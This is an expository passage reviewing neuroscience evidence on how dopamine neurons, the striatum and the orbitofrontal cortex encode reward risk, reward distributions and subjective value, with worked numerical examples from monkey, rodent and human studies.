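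In a further test, each cue signaled one of two amounts of juice at even odds, and the slow rise grew with the gap between the amounts. The rise therefore followed the spread of the outcomes rather than their entropy. Entropy also peaks at a probability of 0.5, but it is one bit for any two equally likely outcomes, however far apart they are.

Like other dopamine ramps, this rise is a problem for the temporal-difference rule, because learning should have removed it. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, proposed that it comes from averaging over trials. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so their firing can rise much further than it can fall. In the recordings, it rose about 270% above baseline for positive errors and fell only about 55% below baseline for negative ones.

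Suppose that only a fraction $d$ of each negative error shows up in the firing. Once the animal has learned the expected value, the average response at the outcome is

$$p(m-pm) - d(1-p)pm = (1-d)\,p(1-p)\,m$$

For a fixed reward, the average response is proportional to the variance. In the simulation, negative errors are scaled by $d = 1/6$. A gamble with an even chance of 4 drops or nothing produces errors of +2 and −2, which appear as +2 and −0.33 and average +0.83 instead of 0. This average looks like a risk signal, although each response is a prediction error.

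Niv and colleagues explained the rise before the outcome by the way errors move backward during learning. Suppose the moment just before the juice has a value of 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. A delivery raises the value to 2.2, so on the next trial an error of +0.2 appears one step earlier. An omission instead produces an error of −0.2 at that step, but only −0.03 of it shows in the activity. The average is again above zero, though smaller than at the outcome, and it shrinks further with each earlier step. The activity averaged over many trials therefore slopes up towards the reward, even though a single trial would contain only scattered increases and decreases. Niv and colleagues used a very high learning rate of 0.8 in their simulation, but they expected a much lower rate to suffice if many neurons were active at each moment.

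Niv and colleagues' best evidence came from tasks in which the cue disappeared before the juice was due. The monkeys then had to judge the timing themselves, so a signal of uncertainty should have been at least as strong as when the cue stayed on. But the slow rise was small or absent, while the extra activity at the outcome remained. Niv and colleagues attributed this to slower learning across the gap, since less of each error is passed back to earlier moments when the learning rate is low.

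Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2005), in *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty*, replied that leftover errors should depend on what happened the last time the monkey saw the cue. For a cue that was rewarded half the time, they compared trials after a reward with trials after an omission. Activity just before the outcome did not differ significantly in 51 of 54 neurons, and chance alone would produce about three exceptions.

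This null result is stronger evidence than is usual for neurons that fire so rarely, because the averaging account predicts a large difference. Immediately before the outcome, activity should be above baseline after a delivery and below it after an omission, so the gap between the two should be larger than the average rise. The average rise was detectable, so the gap should have been too.

Fiorillo and colleagues' other main objection is less decisive. The slow rise in firing grew with the gap between the two possible amounts of juice, but the response to the juice itself was rescaled and stayed the same. They argued that equal errors at the outcome should produce equal errors at earlier points in later trials. But Niv and colleagues already assumed that learning corrects for the distorted firing. If it also corrected for the rescaling, wider gaps could still produce larger changes in value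 and larger errors on the next trial.

Later work supported one part of the averaging account. In *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022) found that dopamine activity in mice moves gradually backward in time from the reward to the cue, both in the cells and in the dopamine they release in the ventral striatum. The finding doesn't establish that this process produced the slow rise in trained monkeys.

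Other studies of sustained activity did not find the link with risk. *Tonic firing mode of midbrain dopamine neurons continuously tracks reward values* (Wang, Toyoshima and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from 99 dopamine neurons in monkeys watching a coloured bar that showed how much juice was coming. When the bar grew steadily until it stopped at an unpredictable moment, 19 neurons increased their firing as it grew. The same 19 showed no steady increase before a reward of uncertain size. The growing bar may have produced a stream of small positive prediction errors, since each moment of further growth raised the expected amount of juice. Consistent with this, many neurons fired less when the growth stopped.

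*Anticipation of Appetitive Operant Action Induces Sustained Dopamine Release* found that, in rats trained to act for food pellets, cutting the probability of food from 1 to 0.5 did not change sustained dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The sustained release disappeared when the rats had to press the lever before the cue, which suggests that it reflected an upcoming action. In *Fluorescence detection of dopamine signaling to the primate striatum*, Yan, Amita and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in monkeys at probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 and did not report a peak at 0.5. But their cue disappeared a second before the outcome, so even the original researchers would have expected little or no rise.

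Dopamine can also ramp up for reasons unrelated to the spread of rewards. Mikhael et al. argued that prediction errors should ramp when an animal is unsure where it is in a task and sensory feedback keeps correcting its estimate. One cause that Lloyd and Dayan (2015) suggested in *Tamping Ramping* is that the animal gradually becomes less uncertain about when it will act. So although the test of the last outcome counts against the simple averaging account, a slow rise in dopamine is not by itself evidence of a risk signal.

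### Risk in the human brain

Kerstin Preuschoff, Peter Bossaerts and Steven Quartz (2006) used ten cards numbered 1 to 10 to vary the probability of winning. Each participant bet on which of two cards would be higher, saw the first card, and saw the second a few seconds later. If the bet was on the second card and the first was a 3, seven of the nine remaining cards would win. For the same bet, a 1 guaranteed a win and a 10 guaranteed a loss, so either card removed all risk.

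In the first second after the first card, activity in the ventral striatum rose with the chance of winning. During the six seconds between the cards, activity there was highest near even odds. One part of the left ventral striatum showed both patterns. The betting period served as a check because everyone then had a 50% chance of winning. Schultz and colleagues note that activity during that period was about the same as at even odds after the first card.

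Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, tracked errors in predicted risk. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance that remains after the first card averages about 0.15, which is the predicted risk. A 1 or a 10 reduces the variance to 0, an error of −0.15, while a 5 leaves it at about 0.25, an error of +0.10. The brain could therefore use such errors to learn to predict risk, much as it learns to predict reward.

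The difference in timing is less certain than it appears. The statistical model assumed that the risk signal was sustained, because the dopamine recordings had shown sustained activity, so the later, longer time course partly reflects that assumption. Risk was also tied to information, since participants learn most from the second card when the odds are even, which is also when risk is highest. A brain area that prepared for information would therefore have shown the same peak. A general change in alertness is a less likely explanation, because participants responded to the second card equally fast at all levels of risk.

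Tobler and colleagues (2007) showed participants pictures that stood for different amounts and probabilities of money. Activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex followed variance but not expected value, and peaked after about four seconds, compared with six in the card task. They also gave each participant four choices between a safe and a risky option with the same expected value. The response to risk was stronger in the outer orbitofrontal cortex in people who avoided the gambles, and in a more central part in people who sought them.

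The reported correlations between brain activity and risk attitude were high, at 0.74 and 0.85, but the true values are probably lower. The researchers first searched the brain for places where activity correlated with attitude, then plotted the correlation in those places, which favours places where noise strengthens the correlation. The plots compared seven risk seekers with six risk avoiders, and four choices are a coarse measure of a person's attitude.

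These tasks gave people known probabilities. Ming Hsu, Colin Camerer and colleagues compared known odds with ambiguous ones, where participants lacked some information, such as the mix of cards in a deck. The orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala were more active for ambiguous choices, and the orbitofrontal difference was larger in people who disliked ambiguity more. The caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, was more active for known risks, and its activity also correlated with the expected value of what people chose. A signal for uncertainty in one task may therefore differ from a signal for the variance of known rewards in another.

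### A record of spread and an attitude to it

Financial theory often describes an option's worth as its expected value minus some multiple of its variance:

$$\text{worth} = \text{expected value} - b \times \text{variance}$$

Two monkeys offered the same gamble face the same variance but can have different values of $b$. The even gamble on 4 drops is worth 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 drop to a monkey with $b = 0.25$ and 3 drops to a monkey with $b = -0.25$. The first should prefer a certain 2 drops and the second should gamble, even though neurons in both could encode the variance identically.

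A curved utility function can produce a similar trade-off. For a gamble with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$E[U(x)] \approx U(\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,U''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$$

Here $U''$ measures the curvature of the utility function and takes the place of the risk attitude. If utility is the square of the number of drops, $U''$ is 2 and the gamble is worth 4 + ½ × 2 × 4 = 8, the same as the average of the two utilities. For other curves the formula is approximate. The brain could combine a mean with a variance or average the utilities directly, and the choices might look the same either way.

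A neuron that encodes the spread of possible rewards should respond to risk in the same way whether an animal likes or dislikes gambles, while one that encodes the risky option's subjective value should respond in opposite ways. Alikaya and colleagues note that monkeys tend to seek risk when rewards are small, which makes some of the monkey recordings hard to interpret. For example, neurons in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the midline towards the back of the brain, fired more around eye movements as the options became riskier. If the monkeys liked the riskier options, this activity could have reflected their preference rather than the spread of rewards.

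To separate risk from subjective value, O'Neill and Schultz (2010), in *Coding of reward risk by orbitofrontal neurons is mostly distinct from coding of reward value*, also used guaranteed rewards of different sizes. A neuron that tracked subjective value should respond to a larger guaranteed drink as well as to a gamble the monkey liked. Many orbitofrontal neurons changed their firing steadily with the variance of two equally likely amounts but not with the size of guaranteed rewards, and only a small fraction coded both. This is stronger evidence than the cingulate result that neurons represent the spread of possible rewards, but it doesn't show that the monkeys used this information to choose.

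Schultz and colleagues suggest that a risk signal might also help the animal learn. The signal could help to divide prediction errors by the standard deviation of reward, or increase attention so that the animal learns more from the outcome. Neither use requires the animal to compare risks when it chooses.

### How a population can learn the whole range

The brain might not need separate neurons for variance. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, many units learn different estimates of the same reward, and together the estimates describe the range of possible outcomes. Each unit $i$ computes its own error, $\delta_i = r - V_i$, for a cue followed directly by a reward, but it uses different learning rates for positive and negative errors:

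$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases}\alpha_i^+\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0\\ \alpha_i^-\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i < 0\end{cases}$$

An optimistic unit makes larger adjustments for good surprises, and a pessimistic unit makes larger adjustments for bad ones. For a reward $m$ with probability $p$, the estimate settles where the average increase equals the average decrease:

$$p\,\alpha_i^+(m - V_i) = (1-p)\,\alpha_i^- V_i$$

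Let $\tau_i = \alpha_i^+/(\alpha_i^+ + \alpha_i^-)$ be the share of the learning rate that goes to positive errors. At even odds the solution is $V_i = \tau_i m$. For the gamble on 4 drops, a unit with $\tau = 0.9$ settles at 3.6. If its learning rates are 0.18 for positive errors and 0.02 for negative ones, a delivery raises the estimate by 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072 and an omission lowers it by 0.02 × 3.6 = 0.072, so the changes cancel.

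Three units would settle on the following estimates:

| Reward after the cue | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 drops for certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 drops at 50% | 0.4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 4 drops at 90% | 2 | 3.6 | 3.95 |

The middle unit learns the expected value as before, so its estimate is the same for the first two cues. The outer units have the same estimate for the certain juice, but their estimates for the even gamble differ by 3.2 drops. For the 90% cue, the pessimistic unit's estimate is much further from the middle estimate than the optimistic unit's is, which reflects the small chance of a large disappointment. With more units, the estimates describe the distribution in more detail.

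Engineers also use other versions. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes one type that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns, which could correspond to neurons each tuned to one amount. Other types adjust the estimates until they match particular statistics of the distribution, as the units in the example do.

The unequal learning rates alone can produce a risk attitude. A learner with only the pessimistic unit would value the even gamble at 0.4 drops and the certain juice at 2, so it would avoid the gamble without recording any spread. A learner with all three units records the spread, but its choices depend on how it weights their estimates.

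### Looking for the distribution in neurons

In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues tested this theory on dopamine neurons in mice. If all the neurons used the same expected value, they should all switch from a decrease to an increase in firing at about the same reward size, the *reversal point*. According to *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, the neurons instead had different reversal points. They also differed in how they weighted positive and negative errors, and this weighting was correlated with the reversal point, as the theory requires. The researchers could also reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity.

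Different reversal points alone would be weak evidence, because they would also arise if each dopamine neuron used only part of the brain's information, as Daw, Witten and colleagues proposed. The link between reversal point and error weighting is a better test, because their proposal does not obviously predict it. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding* suggests that the unequal weighting may arise from differences in how neurons normalise rewards, a process that makes their responses flatten as rewards grow. The learned distribution could then be a side effect of normalisation.

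*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (Muller and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern outside the dopamine system, in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Single neurons there carried different value predictions, which correlated with how the neurons scaled positive and negative prediction errors. The differences held across features of the stimuli, so they did not simply reflect a neuron's preference for a particular picture. The neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. That result tests the learning process as well as its end state, and is harder to explain by fixed differences in tuning. The researchers add that the theory does not explain all the diversity of prefrontal responses.

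Two studies published in 2025 extended the evidence in mice. Sousa and colleagues, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found that dopamine neurons differed in their tuning to reward size and in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards. The researchers used less than half a second of activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely and when. Decoding this map doesn't prove that the brain uses it, but the predicted timing correlated with the mice's anticipatory behaviour, which makes it more plausible that the brain uses the timing information.

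Lowet and colleagues, in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, varied the mean and variance of rewards independently of the odours that predicted them. Striatal activity carried information about variance that did not depend on the particular odour. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine input, this information became disorganised, but the coding of the mean survived. A general loss of reward information would not easily explain this effect, though riskier odours might also have made the mice more alert.

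The study also found that the striatum's two main types of output neuron, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors, coded different parts of the reward distribution. D1 neurons mostly coded the upper end and D2 neurons the lower end. This fits with earlier recordings in *Differential coding of reward and movement information* (Shin, Kim and Jung, 2018), where D1 neurons tended to fire more, and D2 neurons less, as reward value increased.

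A simple calculation shows how two such groups could represent value and spread separately. Suppose D1 activity equals the optimistic estimate, and D2 activity equals 4 minus the pessimistic estimate, so that it rises as prospects get worse. The certain 2 drops then produce activity of 2 in both groups, and the even gamble produces 3.6 in both. The difference between the groups is 0 for both options because they have the same mean, but the sum rises from 4 for the certain drops to 7.2 for the gamble. A certain 3 drops would produce 3 in D1 and 1 in D2, which changes the difference to 2 and leaves the sum at 4.

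*Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (2016) had already proposed this arrangement. In its models, the difference between D1 and D2 connection strengths encodes the mean reward, and their sum encodes the spread. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) builds on this idea to explain when animals explore. Neither account requires a large population of neurons with finely graded degrees of optimism, so evidence that D1 and D2 neurons together encode variance does not by itself favour the full distributional theory.

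Unequal error weighting may also have drawbacks. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) fitted separate positive and negative learning rates to dopamine neurons grouped by the part of the striatum they probably project to. In simulations, two of the groups estimated values more accurately than a single mixed population, but two others consistently underestimated rewards. Those two would keep signalling positive errors for fully predicted rewards, which might explain some of the dopamine responses that persist after training. But a population of mostly pessimistic estimates would represent the upper end of the reward distribution poorly.

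### Do these signals change risk-taking?

The dopamine recordings and the scans of known risks came from periods without a choice, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledge, and Lowet's mice were not choosing between options either. The slow rise in dopamine also comes too late to influence a decision to gamble directly, because it occurs after the cue, while the animal waits for the outcome. To make a risky option attractive, the rise would have to affect what the animal learns about the cue. But Niv and colleagues point out that the burst at the cue showed no sign of this, because it simply increased with probability.

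Uncertainty can affect behaviour even when no outcome depends on a choice. Animals often approach a cue more persistently if food follows it half the time than if food always follows it, although the expected value is half as large. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) calls the theoretical basis of this effect poorly understood. A risk signal might contribute to the effect, but so might repeated prediction errors.

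Brain damage and drugs provide broader causal evidence. People with orbitofrontal damage choose badly in the Iowa gambling task, in which players learn from experience which decks of cards pay best. They might misjudge risk, or they might fail to change a habit once a good deck turns bad. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* notes that dopamine, acetylcholine and serotonin all affect risky decisions. These chemicals act on many processes, so a drug could change how people gamble without acting on a record of how much rewards vary.

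The D1–D2 models show how a drug could change an animal's attitude to risk without changing its stored estimates. Suppose a higher background level of dopamine multiplies D1 activity by 1.2 and D2 activity by 0.8 at the moment of choice. In the example above, the gamble then scores 1.2 × 3.6 − 0.8 × 3.6 = 1.44 and the certain juice scores 0.8, so the animal gambles. If the multipliers are reversed, the scores become −1.44 and −0.8, and the animal takes the certain juice.

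Zalocusky and colleagues (2016), in *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making*, used a more precise intervention, stimulating D2 neurons in the nucleus accumbens with light while rats were deciding between a steady reward and a variable one. Rats that normally preferred the risky option immediately became more cautious. The direction of the effect fits the models, in which more weight on D2 activity makes gambles less attractive. However, the natural activity they imitated signalled recent disappointing outcomes, not the variance of the rewards on offer. The rats may have gambled less because the risky option seemed to have given poor rewards recently, which would be a change in its estimated value. To show that variance itself guides choice, researchers would need to disrupt a variance signal like the one Lowet found, keep the coding of the mean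 intact, and then offer a gamble against a certain reward of the same expected value.

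## Do prefrontal neurons rank different goods on one scale?

Most of the gambles so far offered one kind of reward, so an animal could compare them by amount and probability. When one offer is apple juice and the other is grape juice, comparing amounts doesn't show which is better. If the brain values both juices on one scale, some neurons should respond equally to amounts of the two that the animal finds equally attractive.

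### An exchange rate for juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, looked for such neurons in monkeys. A monkey kept its eyes on the centre of a screen while two groups of coloured squares appeared, one to the left and one to the right. The colour stood for a type of juice and the number of squares for its amount. After a delay of a second or two, the monkey looked towards one group and received the juice it stood for.

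Monkeys generally prefer grape juice to apple juice, but they will take the apple juice if there is enough of it. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape juice over three of apple half the time. For that monkey, one unit of grape is worth three of apple, so two units of grape are worth six.

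The exchange rate depends on the monkey, the juices and the day. *Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa Schioppa, 2010) shows a session in which one unit of water was worth 4.1 units of low-sugar Kool-Aid. This figure is the point where an S-shaped curve, fitted to how often the monkey chose the Kool-Aid as its amount grew, crosses 50%. The monkey was never offered exactly 4.1 units. The estimate also relies on the assumption that twice as much juice is worth twice as much. That is only approximately true, since Stauffer and colleagues found that the utility of juice to monkeys follows a curve, not a straight line, as the amount increases.

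The researchers compared each neuron's firing with many candidate quantities, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them. Three kinds of cell described the population best. Offer value cells follow the value of one juice on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it, chosen value cells follow the value of the juice it takes, and chosen juice cells follow only which juice it takes. Suppose one drop of juice A is worth three drops of juice B. In units of B, the cells would follow these quantities:

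| Offer | Monkey takes | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 1 B | A | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 A or 1 B | A | 6 | 1 | 6 | A |

In the last two rows, the monkey drinks six drops of B or two drops of A, and a chosen-value cell should fire at the same rate for both.

This lets us estimate the exchange rate from a neuron's firing. Suppose a chosen value cell's firing rises by $a_A$ spikes a second for each drop of A the monkey takes, and by $a_B$ for each drop of B. If the firing tracks value, the ratio $a_A/a_B$ should equal the exchange rate measured from the monkey's choices. For one neuron the ratio was 3.0 ± 1.4, and the exchange rate from choices was 3.2. One neuron with that much uncertainty is weak evidence, but Padoa-Schioppa made the same comparison for 817 chosen value responses and found that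 the two ratios tended to rise and fall together.

That comparison is the main evidence for a common scale. Offer value cells alone can't provide this evidence, because each tracks the value of only one juice.

Schultz's laboratory tested for a common scale with bundles that each contained two rewards. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, on Wolfram Schultz's website, a single neuron responded similarly to bundles the monkey liked equally, even though they contained different amounts of juice. It responded more to a preferred bundle even when the other bundle held more of one component. Other studies varied what the monkeys had to give up. In one, described in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011), male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and orbitofrontal activity followed the value implied by that trade.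 In rats, however, separate groups of orbitofrontal cells seem to code the amount of food and the delay before it, so the common scale may not extend to rodents.

### How distinct the three classes are

Offer value and chosen value responses are about equally common. A pooled data set that Padoa-Schioppa analysed contained 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. Each response is the activity of one cell in one part of the trial, so one cell can contribute several. At any given moment, most neurons do not follow chosen value. In *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices*, 14.3% of orbitofrontal neurons followed it just after the offers appeared, and 10.5% late in the delay.

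The classes might also be partly a product of the analysis, since the researchers chose the candidate quantities first and then sorted neurons by the best fit. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, instead grouped the responses of 1,008 neurons by similarity before testing which quantities matched the groups. The responses fell into separate clusters. When they looked for the best four quantities, they found the two offer values, the chosen value and the chosen juice.

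But the best description by their statistical measure had only two quantities, the value of A when the monkey took A and the value of B when it took B. Each of these cells would follow a single juice, so none would put both juices on one scale. Onken and colleagues attribute this result to the measure's penalty for extra groups and to the strong correlations between the candidate quantities in the juice task. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a separate class of chosen value cells still depends partly on how one analyses the data.

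Results were less orderly in a different task, where monkeys chose between gambles that paid water. Some gambles revealed their outcome early, and the monkeys would give up some water for this information. Orbitofrontal neurons coded both the water and the information, but did not systematically combine the two as the monkeys' choices did. Blanchard and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that the neurons don't form classes. Onken and colleagues reply that separate groups of cells may have coded the value of informative and uninformative gambles, much as offer value cells do for juices, and that Blanchard's analysis would have missed them. They may be right about the classes, but the monkeys did trade water against information, so some part of the brain must have combined the two.

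### Goods rather than movements

An offer value cell for apple juice responds the same way whether the juice is on the left or the right, and a chosen value cell's firing does not depend on which way the monkey has to look to get the juice. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that responses among 786 orbitofrontal neurons typically didn't depend on where the offers were. The actions in that task also differed in cost, and some neurons followed the value of a particular juice while others followed the value of the low-cost or high-cost option. A separate study, *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, found that neurons there were not tuned to location.

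In the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, by contrast, the activity of neurons recorded in the same animals and task varied with the location of the chosen offer and the target of the eye movement, but not with the values of the individual offers. The brain may first compare goods and then plan the movement to obtain the chosen one. The recordings are consistent with this, but they don't rule out a direct comparison of movements, because a brain that worked that way could still have an area that represents goods regardless of their position.

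### What a preference ordering demands

A ranking requires the chooser to prefer one of any two offers or be indifferent between them. The ranking must also be transitive, so someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon must prefer lobster to salmon.

Exchange rates make this stricter. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one of A must be worth six of C. Suppose a monkey instead treats one drop of A as equal to four of C. Drop for drop, it still ranks A above B and B above C. But no single set of values can explain its choices, because it would take five drops of C over one of A, treat one of A as equal to two of B, and take two of B over five of C.

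In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) tested whether the neural values could support a single ranking of different goods. They added a third juice and offered all three possible pairs within each session, recording 557 neurons over 124 sessions. A cell that tracked the value of juice B fired at the same rate for a given amount of B whether the alternative was juice A or juice C. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad call this menu invariance.

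If a good's value does not depend on the alternative offered with it (menu invariance), a monkey that always takes the higher-valued option cannot choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Such an intransitive cycle would require at least one good to be worth more against one alternative than against another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that menu invariance may explain why human and animal choices are mostly transitive, and they note that people with orbitofrontal damage make intransitive choices more often than controls.

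Transitive choices are weak evidence for menu-invariant values, because choices can be transitive without them. Suppose a neuron divided each value by the sum of the two values on offer. Its response to juice B would change with the alternative, but the larger value would still be larger, so the choices would be transitive. An agent without values could also choose transitively by learning a separate tendency for each pair of juices, provided that experience made those tendencies consistent. Even if menu-invariant neurons exist, they explain transitive choices only if the choices depend on them. Behavioural economists can also design conditions in which people choose intransitively, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai ask whether menu invariance would break down in those conditions.

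### A scale that stretches

The same neurons do change with context over a longer period. When the largest amount of a juice on offer increases, an offer value cell responds less to each drop of it. Its firing is roughly

$$f = f_0 + \Delta f \times \frac{V}{R}$$

where $f_0$ is the firing for a zero offer, $\Delta f$ is how far the cell's firing can rise, $V$ is the value of the offer, and $R$ is the largest value of that juice in the session. Some of the adjustment happens from one trial to the next, but a full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

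Range adaptation could distort choices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which juice A varies between 0 and 2 drops and juice B between 0 and 5. One drop of A raises the A cells' firing halfway to its maximum, and 2.5 drops of B do the same for the B cells. If B then varies between 0 and 10 drops, it takes 5 drops to reach the halfway point. A brain that compared raw firing rates would now value one drop of A at 5 drops of B instead of 2.5. Offered one drop of A or three of B, it would choose B under the first range and A under the second.

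The researchers looked for this distortion in 220 sessions, halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. If the monkeys had compared raw firing rates, the exchange rate should have changed by a factor of two. On average, the ratio between the two exchange rates was 1.006, indistinguishable from no change. So if the offer value cells drive the choice, something downstream must undo the adaptation. Rustichini and colleagues propose that the connections leading out of these cells change in strength with the range. When the range of B doubles, the cells' response to each drop halves, and connections twice as strong would cancel the effect. Their theory predicts this rescaling, but they left it for future experiments to test.

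Although this adaptation has to be undone, it can still help because neurons are noisy, and spreading a small range of values over the full range of firing makes neighbouring offers easier to tell apart. Choices should then be more consistent in sessions with narrower ranges. They were in both monkeys, although the correlations were modest (−0.41 and −0.26).

The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes. Menu invariance means that the response to B is the same on neighbouring trials whether the alternative is A or C. Range adaptation depends on the amounts of B offered over many trials, and each group of offer value cells adapts only to the range of its own juice. In the experiment with three juices, the monkey saw all the pairs in the same session, so each juice kept the same range whatever the alternative was. Even an uncorrected comparison would then be transitive,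 because every offer would have a single score, $V/R$. However, it would use the wrong exchange rates, and choices based on it would become inconsistent once the ranges changed.

Range adaptation may also explain an older result. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported that orbitofrontal neurons responded to a reward according to how it ranked against the other reward in the same block of trials. A neuron that encodes rank has no fixed scale of value. But a neuron that encodes the value of both rewards and adapts to their range would also respond differently to apple if apple were the better reward in one block and the worse in the next. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai prefer this second explanation.

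Adaptation still limits what "one scale" can mean. A given firing rate in an offer value cell corresponds to different amounts of juice in different sessions, and to different values for different juices in the same session. If the brain has a fixed scale of value, it appears only after this adaptation has been corrected for. Like dopamine responses to juice, these neurons do not provide a record of absolute value.

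### Willingness to pay

In 2007 Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty and Antonio Rangel scanned hungry volunteers as they bid for snacks. A computer then drew a random price, and volunteers who had bid at least that much bought the snack at the drawn price. This rule made it best to bid exactly what the snack was worth to them. Someone who valued it at $2 might have to pay $2.50 if they bid $3, or miss the chance to buy it for $1.50 if they bid $1. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose with the bids. In control trials, the researchers told volunteers how much to bid, so they saw the same foods and made similar responses without having to work out a price. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that value here means what a person will give up for the food, which may differ from how pleasant they find it.

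A common currency has to cover more than food. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list human studies in which people traded money against food, other goods, probability or delay, and others in which people made hypothetical moral choices, weighing the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue. All of these studies found activity related to subjective value in the medial or central orbitofrontal cortex.

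The largest summary is a 2013 meta-analysis by Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable, which combined 206 published fMRI studies. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with subjective value. This held when people faced a decision and when they received an outcome, and for both money and rewards such as food. In the anterior insula, the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal striatum and the thalamus, studies reported both increases and decreases with value, each more often than chance would produce.

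Researchers have mostly recorded the monkey neurons slightly further to the side than the human signal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that scanners pick up a weak and distorted signal from the central orbitofrontal cortex, and that monkeys train for much longer than human volunteers. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) reports that electrodes implanted in patients recorded value signals in both the medial and lateral parts, which suggests the difference comes at least partly from the methods.

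They also address why increases and decreases in firing, both common among monkeys' orbitofrontal neurons, do not cancel out in scans. A small majority of neurons that fire more as value rises can produce the signal. In simulations of a network that constructs values, total activity correlated with value as weakly as in human data (between 0.05 and 0.1) when only 50 to 66% of the units became more active as value rose. In one set of monkey recordings, the share was 53.8%.

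The human studies show that the values of many goods affect activity in the same region. Even a perfect overlap between the signals for money and food would not establish a common scale, because some neurons there could respond only to money and others only to food. The evidence that single neurons encode the values of two goods on one scale still comes from the monkeys' chosen value responses.

### Attention, vigour and salience

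Attention, vigour and salience (how striking a cue is) also tend to rise with expected reward, so any of them could explain a neuron's apparent response to value. Pessiglione and Daunizeau note that when people choose, the most commonly reported signal reflects the value of the chosen option, which is usually also the one they attend to most. In the medial orbitofrontal cortex, value activity may be mixed with activity related to bodily responses such as a change in heart rate.

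Punishment helps separate these explanations. In 2004 Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson promised monkeys a large or small reward for success and threatened them with a large or small penalty for failure. A larger reward and a larger penalty both make a monkey try harder, but the reward improves its prospects while the penalty worsens them. Orbitofrontal neurons responded to reward and penalty in opposite ways, as neurons that encode value should. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, responded to both in the same way. An experimenter who had varied only the reward could have mistaken that activity for a value signal.

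The same reasoning applies to the meta-analysis. Large gains and large losses are both striking, so activity in a region that responds to salience should rise with value in studies of gains and fall with value in studies of losses. Bartra and colleagues suggested that this could explain the mixed results in the insula and similar regions. This explanation fits the ventromedial prefrontal cortex less well, since activity there mostly rises with value.

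Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, separated attention from value directly. Two monkeys saw pairs of pictures that they had learned to associate with different amounts of juice. A cue pointed to either picture, and the monkeys had to watch that location for a change in brightness. Their behaviour and activity in another prefrontal area confirmed that they attended to the cued picture, but orbitofrontal neurons mostly coded the value of the picture associated with more juice.

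So spatial attention cannot explain the value signal. But the neurons represented the less valuable picture only weakly, wherever the monkey attended, which is another difficulty because a comparison needs both values. These monkeys were not choosing between the pictures, however, and the neurons might represent both options more evenly when the monkey has to choose between them.

### From a shared scale to a comparison

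The three cell classes resemble the parts of a decision, with offer values as the input and the chosen juice and its value as the output. *A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* weakens the case that they play those roles. Its network, trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced both the monkeys' choices and the mixture of responses, although nobody had built separate value cells into it. The chosen value cells could also supply the expectation used to compute a prediction error.

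Another possibility is that the neurons represent the outcome in detail. *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* argues that the recorded activity could reflect specific associations, such as which juice is coming and how much, from which the brain works out a value. Such activity would correlate with value because value depends on those details.

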